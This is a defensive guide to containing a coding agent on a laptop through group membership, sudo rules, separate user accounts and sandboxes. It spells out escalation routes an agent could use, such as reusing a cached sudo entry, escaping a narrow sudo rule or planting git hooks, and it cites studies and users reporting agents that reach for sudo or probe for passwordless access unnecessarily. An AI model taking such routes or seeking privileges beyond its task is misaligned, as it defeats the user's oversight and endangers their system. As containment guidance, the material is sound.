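Two harmless commands show whether an account is in the docker group. `id -nG` prints the groups of the shell in which alice runs it, and `getent group docker` prints the group's members on record. To find out what her agent can do, it is best to run `id -nG` in the agent's own shell, because the kernel checks the groups that the process holds.

To leave the group, she runs `sudo gpasswd --delete "$USER" docker`, the command in Docker's instructions. It changes only the laptop's group list, so if her employer manages accounts through a central directory, an administrator has to remove her there.

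The two commands will now give different results. The record no longer lists alice, but `id -nG` still prints docker, and the agent can still use the daemon. Linux reads the record only when she logs in, and every process in the session inherits the groups read at that point. Opening a new terminal doesn't help, because the desktop process that starts it still has the old list. She has to sign out of the whole session and sign in again.

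Even then, a process that Alice left running in the background may survive with its old groups, and a likely example is a coding agent working overnight in a detached terminal. Restarting the laptop ends all of these processes, but containers that the daemon restarts automatically keep access to any directories shared with them earlier. Alice may want to check those containers before she considers the job done.

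The standard installation accepts requests only through the socket, but an administrator can set the daemon to accept them over the network too, so this setting also needs checking. Access over the network doesn't depend on membership of the docker group. Docker warns that containers on the machine may be able to reach a network connection even behind a firewall, and requires certificates to protect it.

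### What requiring sudo changes

If alice is not in the docker group, she has to type `sudo docker` and her password. Her requests to the daemon can still do just as much, but a program can no longer send one merely because it is running in her session. Her browser, her editor and the agent therefore lose access to the daemon unless she steps in. Sudo's own rules determine how long a password entry stays valid and which commands can run without one.

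Docker also documents a middle option, in which Alice stays out of the docker group but sets a password for it. When she needs Docker, she types the password to open a shell, and only that shell has the group's permissions.

| Arrangement | What can reach the daemon | What a request can do | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent membership | Every program in alice's session | Anything root can do | None |
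| Group password | One shell and the programs started from it | Anything root can do | A password for each such shell; new files there normally belong to the docker group |
| `sudo docker` | The command that alice authorises | Anything root can do | Frequent passwords; scripts and editor features that call Docker may fail |

Docker acknowledges that the group password doesn't stop malicious code running as alice, because such code can alter her shell's settings or her scripts and wait until she opens the Docker shell. An agent that she starts from that shell has full access from the beginning. Docker recommends the arrangement mainly for single-user workstations, and suggests rootless mode or a virtual machine for anyone who needs stronger isolation.

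With sudo, alice has to review each request, but the command she sees may not include the information she needs. Many projects use Docker Compose, a tool that starts several containers from a description in a file. The command `sudo docker compose up` doesn't show which host directories the containers will mount. Those are listed in the project's Compose file, which the agent can edit, so she would have to read that file before typing her password.

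### Other groups with the same power

Membership of the lxd group also amounts to root access. LXD, which manages containers and virtual machines on Ubuntu and other distributions, has a daemon that runs as root and accepts requests from members of the group. They can attach the host's directories and devices to a container, so LXD's documentation reserves access for people the owner would trust with root. Incus, a fork of LXD, has a group called incus-admin that gives its members the same access.

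Members of the disk group can also get root access, without going through a daemon. They can read and write the disk directly, which bypasses the file system's permission checks. Debian's documentation describes the group as mostly equivalent to root. Members of the sudo group, called wheel on some distributions, can also become root, but they normally have to enter a password first.

If alice runs `id -nG` and sees a group she doesn't recognise, she should look up whether its members can send commands to a service that runs as root or access the disk directly. Of her three groups, only docker gives the agent root access without her password.

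## What does sudo give an agent, and how can work proceed without it?

Once alice is out of the docker group, sudo is the main remaining route from her account to root. Her agent's shell still belongs to the sudo group, so it needs only her password to run commands as root. The password requirement usually stops the agent, but a password entry stays valid for some minutes after alice types it, and some machines have sudo rules that require no password.

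### The rules file and the password check

To decide whether to run a requested command, sudo looks in `/etc/sudoers`, a file that only root can change, and usually in further files under `/etc/sudoers.d`. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the manual page for these rules, sums up their form as who, where, as whom and what. On Ubuntu, this rule gives the sudo group its power:

`%sudo ALL=(ALL:ALL) ALL`

The percent sign marks a group. The first ALL means the rule applies on every machine, since an organisation may share one rules file across many. The pair in brackets lets the group's members run commands as any account and any group, and the last ALL allows every command. If several rules match a request, sudo applies the last one.

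Sudo then prompts for alice's own password, not root's. A correct password shows that someone who knows it is present, and sudo runs the command.

Sudo also saves a record of the user ID, the terminal, the login session and the time. For the next five minutes, sudo commands from the same terminal need no password. A second terminal has its own record, so sudo asks for the password again there. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*, sudo updates the time whenever it runs a command, so the five minutes count from the last use. An agent that ran a sudo command every four minutes could keep the record valid all afternoon.

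The period before sudo requires a password again varies between systems. Debian's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)* gives 15 minutes for Debian 11, and the macOS edition gives five, with a separate record for each terminal. An administrator can set the period to zero, which makes sudo require a password every time, or keep a single record for all of a user's terminals.

### When an agent can use sudo unasked

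An agent in alice's session can therefore run a command as root without asking her in three situations:

1. A rule with the tag NOPASSWD covers the command. Such a rule normally has no expiry date, and rented cloud machines often come with one that covers everything.
2. Alice has recently typed her password in the terminal where the agent runs. She might install updates, for example, and then start the agent in the same window.
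3. The administrator has chosen a single record for all terminals, and alice has recently typed her password in any of them.

Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) gives one reason its author doesn't run Claude Code under his own account: soon after entering his password, he can "run sudo and pass unchallenged" there.

Many agents run their commands in a shell with no terminal attached. Sudo then ties its record of a password entry to the parent process, usually the shell that issued the command. If the agent starts a new shell for each command, an earlier password entry doesn't carry over, and the agent can't enter the password again because there is no terminal for the prompt. *Granting Sudo or Write Access to Non-Interactive AI Agents on Linux* (2026) describes the result as a deadlock, with a password prompt that nobody can answer.

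The error message can lead people into a worse setup. As quoted in *Regression*, a user's post on the Cursor editor's forum, it suggests passing the password through standard input or a helper program. An agent can do that only if its commands can reach the password, for example in a file or the conversation. A password in a file doesn't lapse after five minutes as sudo's record does, and one in the conversation also goes to the company that runs the model.

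In another forum thread, *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore*, a user complained that the model refused the password he gave it. The reply said that the model treats the password as a leaked credential, and advised opening the command in a full terminal and typing the password there. This keeps the password away from the model, but sudo caches the authentication for that terminal, where the agent may run its next command.

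Alice can run `sudo -l` to list the rules for her account and see which ones need no password. Running `sudo -k` before she starts an agent is worthwhile because it discards sudo's record that she recently entered her password in that terminal.

### Why a rule for one command can grant more

A general passwordless rule gives the agent full root access, so alice might prefer to allow only the one command it keeps needing. That command can still give the agent more access than she intended. Sudo checks the command before it starts, but a program running as root can then do anything its features allow. Editors and pagers (programs that show long text a screen at a time) can usually start other programs, which also run as root. Illuminated Computing gives an example from the writer's first job, where his sudo rights were limited to editing one web server settings file. He recalls that, when in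 a hurry, he may have used his editor's ability to run commands to get around the limit.

A sudo rule for a program that only writes files can still give an agent full root access, because the agent can use the program to change the file that contains sudo's rules. A rule for a package manager can let the agent run scripts of its choice as root, because the agent chooses which package to install and a package can include scripts that run as root during installation. A rule for `docker` gives the same power as the docker group.

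Loosely written sudo rules can also allow more than intended. Arch Linux's page gives the example of a rule that ends a file name with a wildcard so that operators can read one family of log files. The wildcard also matches a space and a second file name, so operators can read the system's password file. A rule that allows every program except a few doesn't work either, because a user can copy a forbidden program under a new name.

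Sudo can prevent a program from starting others, but the program can still overwrite files as root. `sudoedit` is safer for editing because it opens a temporary copy in an editor that runs with the invoking user's rights, then copies the result back over the original. A sudoers rule can limit `sudoedit` to one file, though that helps little if root later runs the file as a program.

### A narrow rule that holds

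Suppose the shop's tests sometimes leave the database stuck, and alice wants the agent to be able to restart it. She can write a script with one line, `/usr/bin/systemctl restart postgresql`, save it as `/usr/local/sbin/restart-shop-db`, and add this rule:

`alice ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/restart-shop-db ""`

The empty quotation marks forbid any arguments. Without them, the agent could add its own, which is harmless for this script but not for one that passes its arguments on. Root must own the script and every directory in its path, and no other account may have write permission on them, or the agent could replace the script. The script gives the full path of the program it runs, reads no file that the agent can edit, and opens no editor or pager. The most harm the agent can do with this rule is to restart the database at a bad time.

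If alice's general sudo rule comes after the new one in the sudoers files, it takes precedence and sudo asks for the password. Sudo also skips files in `/etc/sudoers.d` whose names contain a dot, so a file called `shop.rules` has no effect. The new rule doesn't remove the rights alice's general rule grants, so it confines an agent only if the agent's account has no other sudo rights.

OpenAI's Codex once had a narrow rule of this kind, which let the container's ordinary user run one script as root to set up a firewall before the agent started. In *fix*, the note attached to a later change, Bolin called the arrangement unnecessary, and the change removed both the rule and sudo from the container. Whoever starts a container can run such a step as root from outside, so the agent never needs that permission.

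### What the password protects on a shared account

A password works best when the person who types it and the program it restrains use different accounts. Alice and her agent share an account, including its settings files. Those files can change what a typed command does. For example, Project Atomic (2015), a Red Hat container project, recommends adding a line to the shell's settings so that typing `docker` runs `sudo docker`. Hostile code running as alice can therefore wait for her to use sudo, just as it can wait for her to open a shell with the docker group's password.

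Programs look for their settings in the user's home directory, so by default sudo points commands at root's home directory instead of alice's. Arch Linux's page strongly discourages changing this, since a root program that reads alice's settings may let her run unrestricted commands.

Withholding the password still prevents accidents. A model that mistakenly tries to reinstall a system package gets an error and has to tell alice. But withholding it only delays an attack by prompt injection or a malicious library until her next sudo command. For stronger protection, alice has to type her password in an account whose files the agent can't write to. If the agent has ever had root, the sudo rules file also needs checking, because an attacker may have added a rule. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, describes Mac malware called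 Dok that adds a rule letting every command run without a password.

### Prompts and logs compared with the docker group

Both routes can lead to full control of the machine, but sudo asks first and keeps a log.

| | Docker group | Sudo with a password | Sudo with a passwordless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | Password, then none while the record is valid | None |
| Default record of who asked | None that lasts | Account, terminal, directory and command | Account, terminal, directory and command |
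| Limits on particular requests | Only with an added plugin | Through the rules | Through the rules |

In April 2015, Red Hat engineer Daniel Walsh rejected a request on the company's bug tracker to open the Docker socket to ordinary users, saying this would give them root access "with no logging". Project Atomic raised the same objection that August and noted that Docker's own list of events disappeared whenever the daemon restarted. It also advised against passwordless sudo rules because they would let any process on the system become root.

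Sudo's log also has gaps. If alice opens a root shell, sudo logs one line for the shell but by default doesn't log the commands run inside it. The log shows alice as the user whether she or her agent ran the command. A process with root can also edit a log on the same machine, so an administrator who wants reliable evidence has to send the log to another machine, which newer versions of sudo support.

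### Jobs that seem to need root

Coding agents mostly ask for root to install software, start a service, change a file's owner or open a low-numbered network port, and each of these tasks has an alternative that doesn't need root.

| Job | Way without root for the agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Install a language tool or library | A package manager that installs into the home directory or the project | The agent can alter what it installs |
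| Install a system library | A conda-style package manager, an image built beforehand, or one command that alice runs | Other versions, a rebuild, or an interruption |
| Start a service | A user service, which runs under alice's account | By default it stops when she logs out |
| Change a file's owner | Prevent the problem, or have alice run the command once | Alice must find what caused it |
| Open a port below 1024 | Use a higher port, such as 8080 | Addresses and settings need the new number |

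Linux restricts low ports because they once indicated that an administrator had started the service. A test server rarely needs a low port. File ownership usually becomes a problem when a container or an earlier sudo command leaves files owned by root in the project. Running the container under alice's user ID keeps it from creating such files. To fix a single file that alice can read in a directory she owns, the agent can copy it and delete the original, because deletion depends on the directory's permissions.

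Installing programs into the home directory avoids root, but an agent that can write there could change programs the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide for agents that handle unpublished security reports, lets sandboxed commands read the directory where the Python tool uv keeps its programs but not write to it. System packages don't have this weakness, because root owns their files.

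Installation steps can run as root inside a container while its image is being built, before the agent starts. The agent can then work in the container as an ordinary user. Adam Warski, for instance, installs a Scala build tool, Claude Code and GitHub's command-line client in his image. Anthropic publishes a ready-made component for adding Claude Code to such an image. With Docker's default daemon, alice still needs sudo to build the image, and she should read the build file first if the agent has edited it.

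For everything else, the agent can write the command and alice can run it. She should check where the code comes from as well as what the command does. `sudo apt-get install` with a plain package name normally fetches a package from the distribution's archive, but `sudo make install` in the project runs instructions as root from files that the agent may have just changed.

### A library and a database for the web shop

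Suppose alice copies the web shop to a new Ubuntu laptop and asks the agent to get the tests passing. The shop resizes product photographs with libvips, a system library, and keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database. The build stops because libvips is missing. Instead of trying sudo, the agent works out everything it will need and gives alice three commands:

1. `sudo apt-get install libvips-dev postgresql`
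2. `sudo -u postgres createuser alice`
3. `sudo -u postgres createdb --owner=alice shop_test`

She opens a separate terminal, reads the commands and types her password once. The first command installs both packages and starts the database. The other two run as the database's own account, not as root, and create an ordinary database user called alice and a test database that alice owns. This user should not be a superuser, because a PostgreSQL superuser can read files and start programs with the rights of the server's account. On Ubuntu, alice's account can then connect from the same machine without a database password, so the agent can create tables and run the tests without sudo.

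The agent could also do the whole job without her. A conda-style package manager can install libvips and PostgreSQL in her home directory, and the agent can create a database there and start the server itself. PostgreSQL won't run as root, and its usual port, 5432, is high enough for any account to use. But a database created this way accepts connections from every local account by default, so Bob could connect as its superuser and run programs as alice. The agent therefore has to restrict connections to her account. The build also has to find libvips in a nonstandard location, and the libvips version may differ from the one on the company's servers.

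For packages that Ubuntu already provides, entering one password seems worth it to avoid the work of installing without root. Installing without root makes more sense on a machine where alice has no sudo rights, or for an agent that has to start work while she is asleep.

### The cost in interruptions

Nobody appears to have published how often agents stop because they lack root, but some users find it tiresome. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent is unable to use sudo due to no TTY*, one user wrote that for a month or two he had been copying every sudo command into a terminal and every result back. Agents mostly need root when a project is new, so a list like the one above can let alice deal with most requests in one interruption, rather than a dozen over several hours as the agent discovers missing packages one at a time.

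Some people remove the prompt instead. Burke's *claude sudo* offers a tool that gives Claude Code passwordless sudo for one session, logs each command and revokes that access at the end. Burke recommends it for disposable or backed-up machines and warns against using it on "your only computer". The tool keeps its log in the user's home directory, where the agent could change it, so the log is more useful for reconstructing a mistake than for detecting an attack.

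Many requests for more rights may also be unnecessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that models often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switch to the more powerful one after a temporary failure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases. For example, an agent might use sudo after an installation fails, even though a second attempt without it would have worked.

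Telling the agent about privileges helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models in 544 benchmark scenarios. Showing each tool's privilege in its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege raised the share of tasks completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case. Even then, almost half the tasks failed or were completed with a risky tool, and results on developers' laptops may differ. Alice could reasonably write in the project's instructions that sudo is unavailable and that the agent should list any commands that need root, but she should still withhold the password.

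Working without sudo is harder when an agent needs containers. The Illuminated Computing author gives Claude its own user account, with no sudo rights and its own ordinary PostgreSQL users, and Claude asks him when something needs root. After months of working this way, his biggest annoyance is Docker, because he won't give the account sudo or add it to the docker group.

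## How is an agent run under a separate user account?

The kernel grants access by account, so alice can take her rights away from the agent by giving it its own account. Its processes then run under a different user ID from hers, and the kernel denies them access to her login keys, mail and other projects. A stray deletion like the one in Mike Wolak's case would destroy the agent's home directory and whatever alice had shared with it, but none of her other files.

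A developer writing at Illuminated Computing uses a separate account for typical reasons. His own account holds cloud credentials, login keys, secrets belonging to dozens of customers, database login scripts, and a browser signed in everywhere. He runs Claude Code with approval prompts off because he finds them too tedious, and he wanted to do so at a tolerable risk. He also suspects that an agent with access to his secrets would send some of them to Anthropic even if it never broke a rule. joshtronic's *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* gives the same main reason, that an agent might find privileged credentials on the machine. As a side benefit, agents in the new account don't inherit the personal shell aliases that had been confusing them.

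A separate account also restricts more than a sandbox that covers only shell commands. Apache Magpie notes that Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside its sandbox, with the rights of the account that started the program. If that is the agent's account, the kernel applies its limits to those tools too. Alice can also distinguish the agent's activity from her own, because `ps -u agent` lists the agent's processes and each new file is owned by the account that created it.

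### Setting up the account on Linux

On Ubuntu or Debian the work takes a few minutes, apart from installing tools:

1. Alice runs `sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent`. The new account gets a home directory and a main group of its own, also called agent. It has no password, so nobody can log in to it with one. `id agent` should list neither sudo nor docker.
2. She closes her own home directory with `chmod 700 /home/alice`. The three digits stand for the owner, the group and everyone else, and each is a sum of read (4), write (2) and execute (1). Mode 700, also written 0700, therefore gives alice everything and closes the directory and its contents to other accounts.
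3. She opens a shell as the agent with `sudo -iu agent` and runs the vendor's usual installer there. Compilers and libraries from Ubuntu's packages already work, because every account can read them, but tools that alice keeps in her home directory need installing again.
4. She starts the agent from a shell of this kind. The `-i` option requests a fresh login, so the shell reads the agent's start-up files and sudo drops most of alice's environment variables. These are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts, and developers often keep access tokens in them.
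5. She asks the agent to run `whoami`, `id -nG`, `env` and `ls /home/alice`. The results should be the name agent, the groups she expects, no secrets, and "Permission denied".

From her own shell, alice can run `sudo -l -U agent`, which should report that the agent may not run sudo. The check matters because joshtronic has seen an agent test for passwordless sudo "on numerous occasions". When alice enters her password for sudo, that doesn't give the agent access, because sudo records the entry under her user ID.

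The Illuminated Computing setup uses `su` instead, in a terminal tab with a yellow status bar that distinguishes the agent's sessions from the user's own. `su` is safer with its `--pty` option, which gives the session its own terminal so that a program in it can't insert keystrokes into the shell it was opened from. Recent versions of sudo create a separate terminal by default.

### Three ways to share the code

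Alice has closed her home directory, so the agent can't reach her web shop project while it is still there. She can move the project to a directory both accounts can use, such as `/srv/shop`, or give the agent a copy.

A common group is the traditional way to share a directory:

- `sudo groupadd shopdev`
- `sudo usermod -aG shopdev alice`
- `sudo usermod -aG shopdev agent`
- `sudo mkdir /srv/shop`
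- `sudo chown alice:shopdev /srv/shop`
- `sudo chmod 2770 /srv/shop`

Both accounts have to log in again before the new group membership takes effect. The leading 2 in the mode assigns everything created in the directory to the group shopdev instead of the creator's primary group, and new subdirectories inherit this setting.

The group also needs write permission, which depends on the umask, a setting that removes permissions from each new file. Programs usually request read and write permission for everyone when they create a file. The common umask 022 removes the group's write permission, so the agent could read a file that alice created but not change it. With `umask 007` in both accounts' shell start-up files, the group keeps its write permission and other accounts get no access.

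This arrangement breaks fairly often. An editor that alice opens from the desktop may not read her shell's start-up file, and a umask can't add permissions that a program didn't request. If she moves a file into the directory, it keeps its old group and mode, but a copy takes the directory's group. A file's owner can repair it with `chgrp shopdev` and `chmod g+rw`. Files that root owns because somebody ran a build with sudo need the copy-and-delete remedy described earlier.

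Access control lists avoid the umask problem. They add entries for particular accounts to a file's nine permission bits, and a directory can have default entries that new files inherit. Once alice has copied the project into `/srv/shop`, two commands cover the existing files and the future ones:

- `setfacl -R -m u:alice:rwX,u:agent:rwX /srv/shop`
- `setfacl -R -d -m u:alice:rwX,u:agent:rwX /srv/shop`

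The kernel ignores the umask for new files in a directory whose access control list (ACL) has default entries. ACLs also allow finer grants, such as read-only access to a directory of documentation, and joshtronic's grants are mostly like this. The usual cause of failure is `chmod`. On a file with an ACL, the group bits limit the permissions of named accounts, so a script that sets mode 644 removes the agent's write permission but leaves its entry in place. `getfacl` shows the permissions still in effect.

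The project is safer in a directory outside alice's home. If it stays in her home directory and an access control list lets the agent pass through, the agent can also open any other file there that everyone may read, provided it can guess the name and no directory on the way blocks it. Many settings files have predictable names and are readable by everyone.

Both kinds of shared directory need extra Git configuration. Git stops with a "dubious ownership" error when another account owns the repository, because a repository's settings can name programs for Git to run. The agent gets this error because alice owns `/srv/shop`. To accept the directory, the agent's account runs `git config --global --add safe.directory /srv/shop`. Setting `core.sharedRepository` to `group` keeps the files that Git itself creates writable for both accounts.

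The refusal protects the agent here instead of alice, because Git checks who owns a repository but not who else can write to it. Alice gets no warning, although the agent can edit the repository's settings and its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit. When alice commits, a commit hook that the agent has written runs with her rights.

With separate clones, hooks and settings stay in the clone where they were created. The agent commits to a full copy of the repository in its own home directory, and alice collects the commits into her own copy. She can add the agent's clone as a remote (another copy that Git exchanges commits with) at the address `agent@localhost:shop`. For this, the laptop has to run an SSH server, and the agent's account has to accept alice's public key. She runs `git fetch agent`, reads the changes and merges what she wants. The fetch starts a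 Git process under the agent's account to read the clone, so the ownership error doesn't occur.

Alice may log in as the agent, but the agent shouldn't be able to log in as alice, because an SSH login normally gives a shell with all her rights. The Illuminated Computing author set up remotes in Claude's clones that point to repositories in his own account. That is acceptable only if Claude never holds anything it could use to log in to that account. Alice can avoid the need for such remotes by pushing her own changes into the agent's clone, to a branch that the agent isn't working on.

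*Running Claude Code as yourself …* describes a Mac set-up. It rejects separate clones of the repository because pushing and pulling add friction, and says people get more done when both accounts can edit the same files.

| | Common group | Access control lists | Separate clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| When alice sees an edit | At once | At once | After a commit and a fetch |
| Who can change the hooks alice runs | Both accounts | Both accounts | Alice |
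| Installed libraries and other files outside Git | Shared | Shared | Each account has its own |
| Common failure | Wrong umask or group | A `chmod` that lowers the limit | Work that nobody has committed or fetched |

Separate clones seem clearly better for an agent that works alone for hours with its prompts off, since alice has to review the result anyway. A shared directory suits short sessions in which she and the agent take turns editing the same file, because it is faster, but it gives her less protection.

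### The web shop under two accounts

Suppose alice chooses the common group for the web shop and wants the agent to fix the failing test again. She has left the docker group and now belongs to the groups alice, sudo and shopdev. The agent belongs to agent and shopdev. Both use umask 007. The agent has just added a file, `discount.py`.

| Path | Owner, group | Mode | What alice can do | What the agent can do |
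|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/alice` | alice, alice | 0700 | Everything | Nothing, including everything beneath |
| `/home/agent` | agent, agent | 0750 | Nothing, except through sudo | Everything |
| `/srv/shop` | alice, shopdev | 2770 | List, create and delete files | The same |
| `/srv/shop/cart.py` | alice, shopdev | 0660 | Read, edit, change the mode | Read and edit |
| `/srv/shop/discount.py` | agent, shopdev | 0660 | Read and edit | Read, edit, change the mode |
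| `/srv/shop/.env` | alice, alice | 0600 | Read and edit | Delete or replace, but not read |
| System list of accounts | root, root | 0644 | Read | Read |
| Docker socket | root, docker | 0660 | Nothing, except through sudo | Nothing |

The agent can read `cart.py`, run the tests with libraries from the system and its own home directory, and save the repair. Alice sees the edit in her open editor. A build script run by one account cannot change the mode of a file that the other account owns, even though both can edit the contents. The resulting error is probably the one Alice will see most often.

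The row for `.env`, where projects keep passwords and access tokens, shows a limit of permissions on single files. In *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, McCanna recommends leaving this file in the project with mode 600, which keeps the agent from reading it. But an agent that can write to the project directory can still replace `.env` with another file, perhaps with a different server address, and alice's next run of the shop would use it. McCanna also offers mode 640 "for extra certainty", although unlike 600, it also lets the file's group read it. Keeping the real secrets in alice's home directory avoids both problems, and the agent can have a separate file with passwords that work only for testing. McCanna has since come to prefer a sandbox, which he finds faster and more flexible.

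### Credentials for the agent

The separate account is of little use if alice copies her own keys into it. For each service the agent asks for, she has to decide whether the agent needs access and, if so, to which part.

For Git, the safest choice is to give the agent no key. The agent commits locally, and alice pushes to GitHub from her own account after reading the changes. The Illuminated Computing author also does the pushing and pulling himself, but he did add a password-protected key for Claude to his GitHub profile. He worries that a future model might install a keylogger to learn the password. A keylogger running under Claude's account could record anything he types in that account, so he would be safer pushing from his own.

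A key on a personal GitHub profile also gives access to every repository the profile can reach. A deploy key works for only one repository and is read-only unless the owner allows writing. An access token can be limited to chosen repositories and given an expiry date. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, micahflee creates a token with selected permissions for agents that run in Docker's sandboxes. Those agents have no SSH key, so they clone over HTTPS. Each agent gets its own clone so that agents can't overwrite each other's files. The same token works for an agent in a separate account.

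An agent whose token is limited to one repository can still do harm there if the token allows writing. Pushing a change may start an automated build on GitHub, and that build may have access to passwords the agent lacks. Alice can require a review before any change reaches the main branch, and give the agent a token that doesn't allow it to edit build instructions.

For the test database, alice repeats the `createuser` and `createdb` commands she used for herself, with agent in place of alice and a new database name. Ubuntu's passwordless local login works only if the database user and the account have the same name, so the agent can connect as agent but not as alice. By default, any database user can connect to any database but can't read its tables without permission. The Illuminated Computing author gives Claude a separate development database as well as a test database.

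The agent also needs credentials for its model provider, and it can normally read them. A separate key with a spending limit limits the cost of a leak. For other services, NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets, which means something outside the agent's control supplies the password so that the agent never holds it.

### The agent-as-unix-user tool

A Linux program called agent-as-unix-user automates most of these steps. *A⁴U²*, its description on the Python package index PyPI, compares the idea with Android, which gives each app its own user account. The program is meant to be simple to reason about and lighter than containers or virtual machines, which take up gigabytes and need starting and stopping. It prints each command before running it, so alice can see what it does to her system.

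`au new` needs root once. It creates an account called agent and a group called su-as-agent, and adds alice to the group. The agent's home directory gets mode 2770 and a default access control list, so both accounts can edit anything either one creates there. The tool then compiles a small set-user-ID program that root owns and only group members can run. alice can then type `au run claude` without entering a password. The program clears the environment except for the language and terminal settings, drops all the groups it inherited from her, switches to the agent's user ID and starts Claude Code.

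Before each run, the tool checks the small program against a stored fingerprint. The agent owns the program's directory, so without this check it could replace the program with another, which alice would then run under her own account.

`au mount add --rw ~/example` makes one of alice's directories available inside the agent's home with write access, and she can also share a directory read-only. The description also includes a service manager command that limits the agent account's login sessions to 16 GB of memory and 1.5 processor cores. This limit applies if she logs in as the agent separately, for example over SSH. It doesn't cover commands started with `au run`, because a process that switches its user ID still counts as part of alice's session.

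The author admits that sharing tools from alice's home directory is awkward, but counts this as a security benefit. If the agent could modify a shared tool, its changes would run with alice's permissions the next time she used it. The claim that the agent "can only break its own home directory" goes too far, because the agent can also damage any directory alice lets it write to, and it can reach the network by default.

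### macOS

On a Mac, alice creates a standard account in System Settings, under Users & Groups. A standard account can't administer the computer and has no sudo rights by default. Closing her home directory matters more than on Ubuntu, because ordinary Mac accounts usually share a main group called staff. Group permissions on her files may therefore apply to the agent, and a umask of 007 would open her new files to it.

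*Running Claude Code as yourself …* uses an account called aicoder, a shared group and inherited access control lists. A sudo rule lets the developer run commands as aicoder without a password. The rule doesn't allow commands as root, so it gives neither account a new route to root. A Mac keeps logins in an encrypted store called the keychain, and aicoder's keychain is still locked when sudo starts a process. The start script uses a password stored in the developer's keychain to unlock aicoder's. Claude Code can't update itself when it runs as aicoder because the developer's account installed it, so the script first runs the update as the developer.

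The script also uses sudo's `-E` option, which passes the developer's whole environment to the agent. This lets the agent use the developer's path settings, but it would also expose any access tokens stored there, so the article warns readers not to keep tokens in their environment. A clean environment is safer, because alice may forget some of the tokens she has put there. Another option, `-H`, selects the home directory of the account that sudo switches to. The article incorrectly says that it keeps the developer's home directory.

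SandVault, a free tool by Patrick Wyatt, combines a limited account with macOS's own sandbox. According to GitPedia's *Sandvault* (2025), a copy of the project's documentation, the account can write to its own home and one shared directory and can read system directories, but it cannot open anything in other users' homes. The sandbox also protects removable drives and files that any user can write to. If the agent works in a separate clone, SandVault adds that clone as a remote in the developer's repository, so the developer can fetch the agent's commits. Wyatt wrote SandVault after exploring Docker, Podman and virtual machines, because he wanted fairly simple isolation that ran natively on a Mac.

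Mike McQuaid, who helps to maintain the Mac package manager Homebrew, recommended the tool in March 2026. McQuaid (2026) considers a good sandbox essential for running agents without permission prompts and liked that this one needed "no Docker nonsense". In Code of Honor's *Mike McQuaid on SandVault and git worktrees*, an interview on Wyatt's site, he adds that his responsibility to Homebrew's users ruled out just turning the prompts off. He accepts that an agent could still send his code away because it is public, but a developer with a private web shop might not accept that risk.

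SandVault has some limitations specific to the Mac. Programs with windows can't run under the agent's account, so a test browser and the iPhone simulator run outside it, and the agent controls them through a network connection on the same machine. Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down* explains that Apple's build tools fail inside SandVault's sandbox because they start their own, and macOS doesn't allow one sandbox within another. Alice can turn off either sandbox and still keep the agent in its separate account. GitPedia also describes permission errors when the developer's umask is 077, and a rebuild command that repairs the access control lists after somebody copies files into the shared directory.

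### Windows

OpenAI's Codex runs commands under separate local accounts on Windows and under the developer's own account on other systems. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows had no built-in sandbox that suited a coding agent. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

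His first version kept the developer's account and needed no administrator rights. It used a restricted token, a set of credentials that makes Windows run an extra check before each write, and this confined changes to the workspace well enough. Blocking the network was harder. The prototype set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. Windows Firewall rules can target an account but not a restricted token, so a rule against the sandbox would also have blocked the developer's network access.

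The current design creates two accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and runs each command as one of them. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. The restricted token still limits where the command can write. In the design Wiesen describes, it keeps the Git directory and Codex's own settings read-only, even inside the workspace.

These accounts don't keep alice's files private. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile, the equivalent of a home directory. OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever the developer can, so the set-up gives the new accounts read access to the profile, the opposite of closing the home directory with mode 0700. Alice gets firm control over the agent's network access and writes, but the contents of her documents may still reach the model.

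OpenAI's user documentation, *Windows*, describes this as the preferred mode and calls it "elevated". Setup requires an administrator's approval, and company policy may forbid new local accounts or deny them the right to log in. If setup is blocked, Codex falls back to an "unelevated" mode, which runs commands under the developer's own account and has weaker network controls.

It is worth checking which account the agent's commands run under. In *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, a discussion of an early version, one tester found that Codex could write outside the workspace. Running `whoami` inside a command showed the tester's own login instead of a sandbox account, and turning off an experimental feature fixed this. The design may change again, since notes on Codex's source code collected by Navigara in September 2026 call both modes legacy and mention a newer mechanism called MXC.

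For other agents, alice can create a standard Windows account by hand and run the agent as that user. Windows will then deny the agent access to her profile, but the agent will have network access unless she blocks it with a firewall rule for its account.

### What the account doesn't stop

A separate account protects files whose permissions keep other users out, but many files on a laptop are readable by every account. This is harmless for the system's programs and most of its settings, but a second project in `/srv` or an old backup on another drive may well be more sensitive. To list the files on the main disk that the agent can change, alice can run `find / -xdev -type f -writable 2>/dev/null` as the agent. On most Linux systems, every account can also see the commands that others are running, including any password typed as part of a command.

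Even under a separate account, the agent may be able to reach services on the same machine, because the kernel doesn't normally check which account a program belongs to when it connects to a local network port. If alice runs a development copy of the shop with an administrator's page that needs no password, the agent can open that page. It can also connect to a cache server or a browser's debugging port. PostgreSQL and the Docker socket are better protected because they check which account is connecting.

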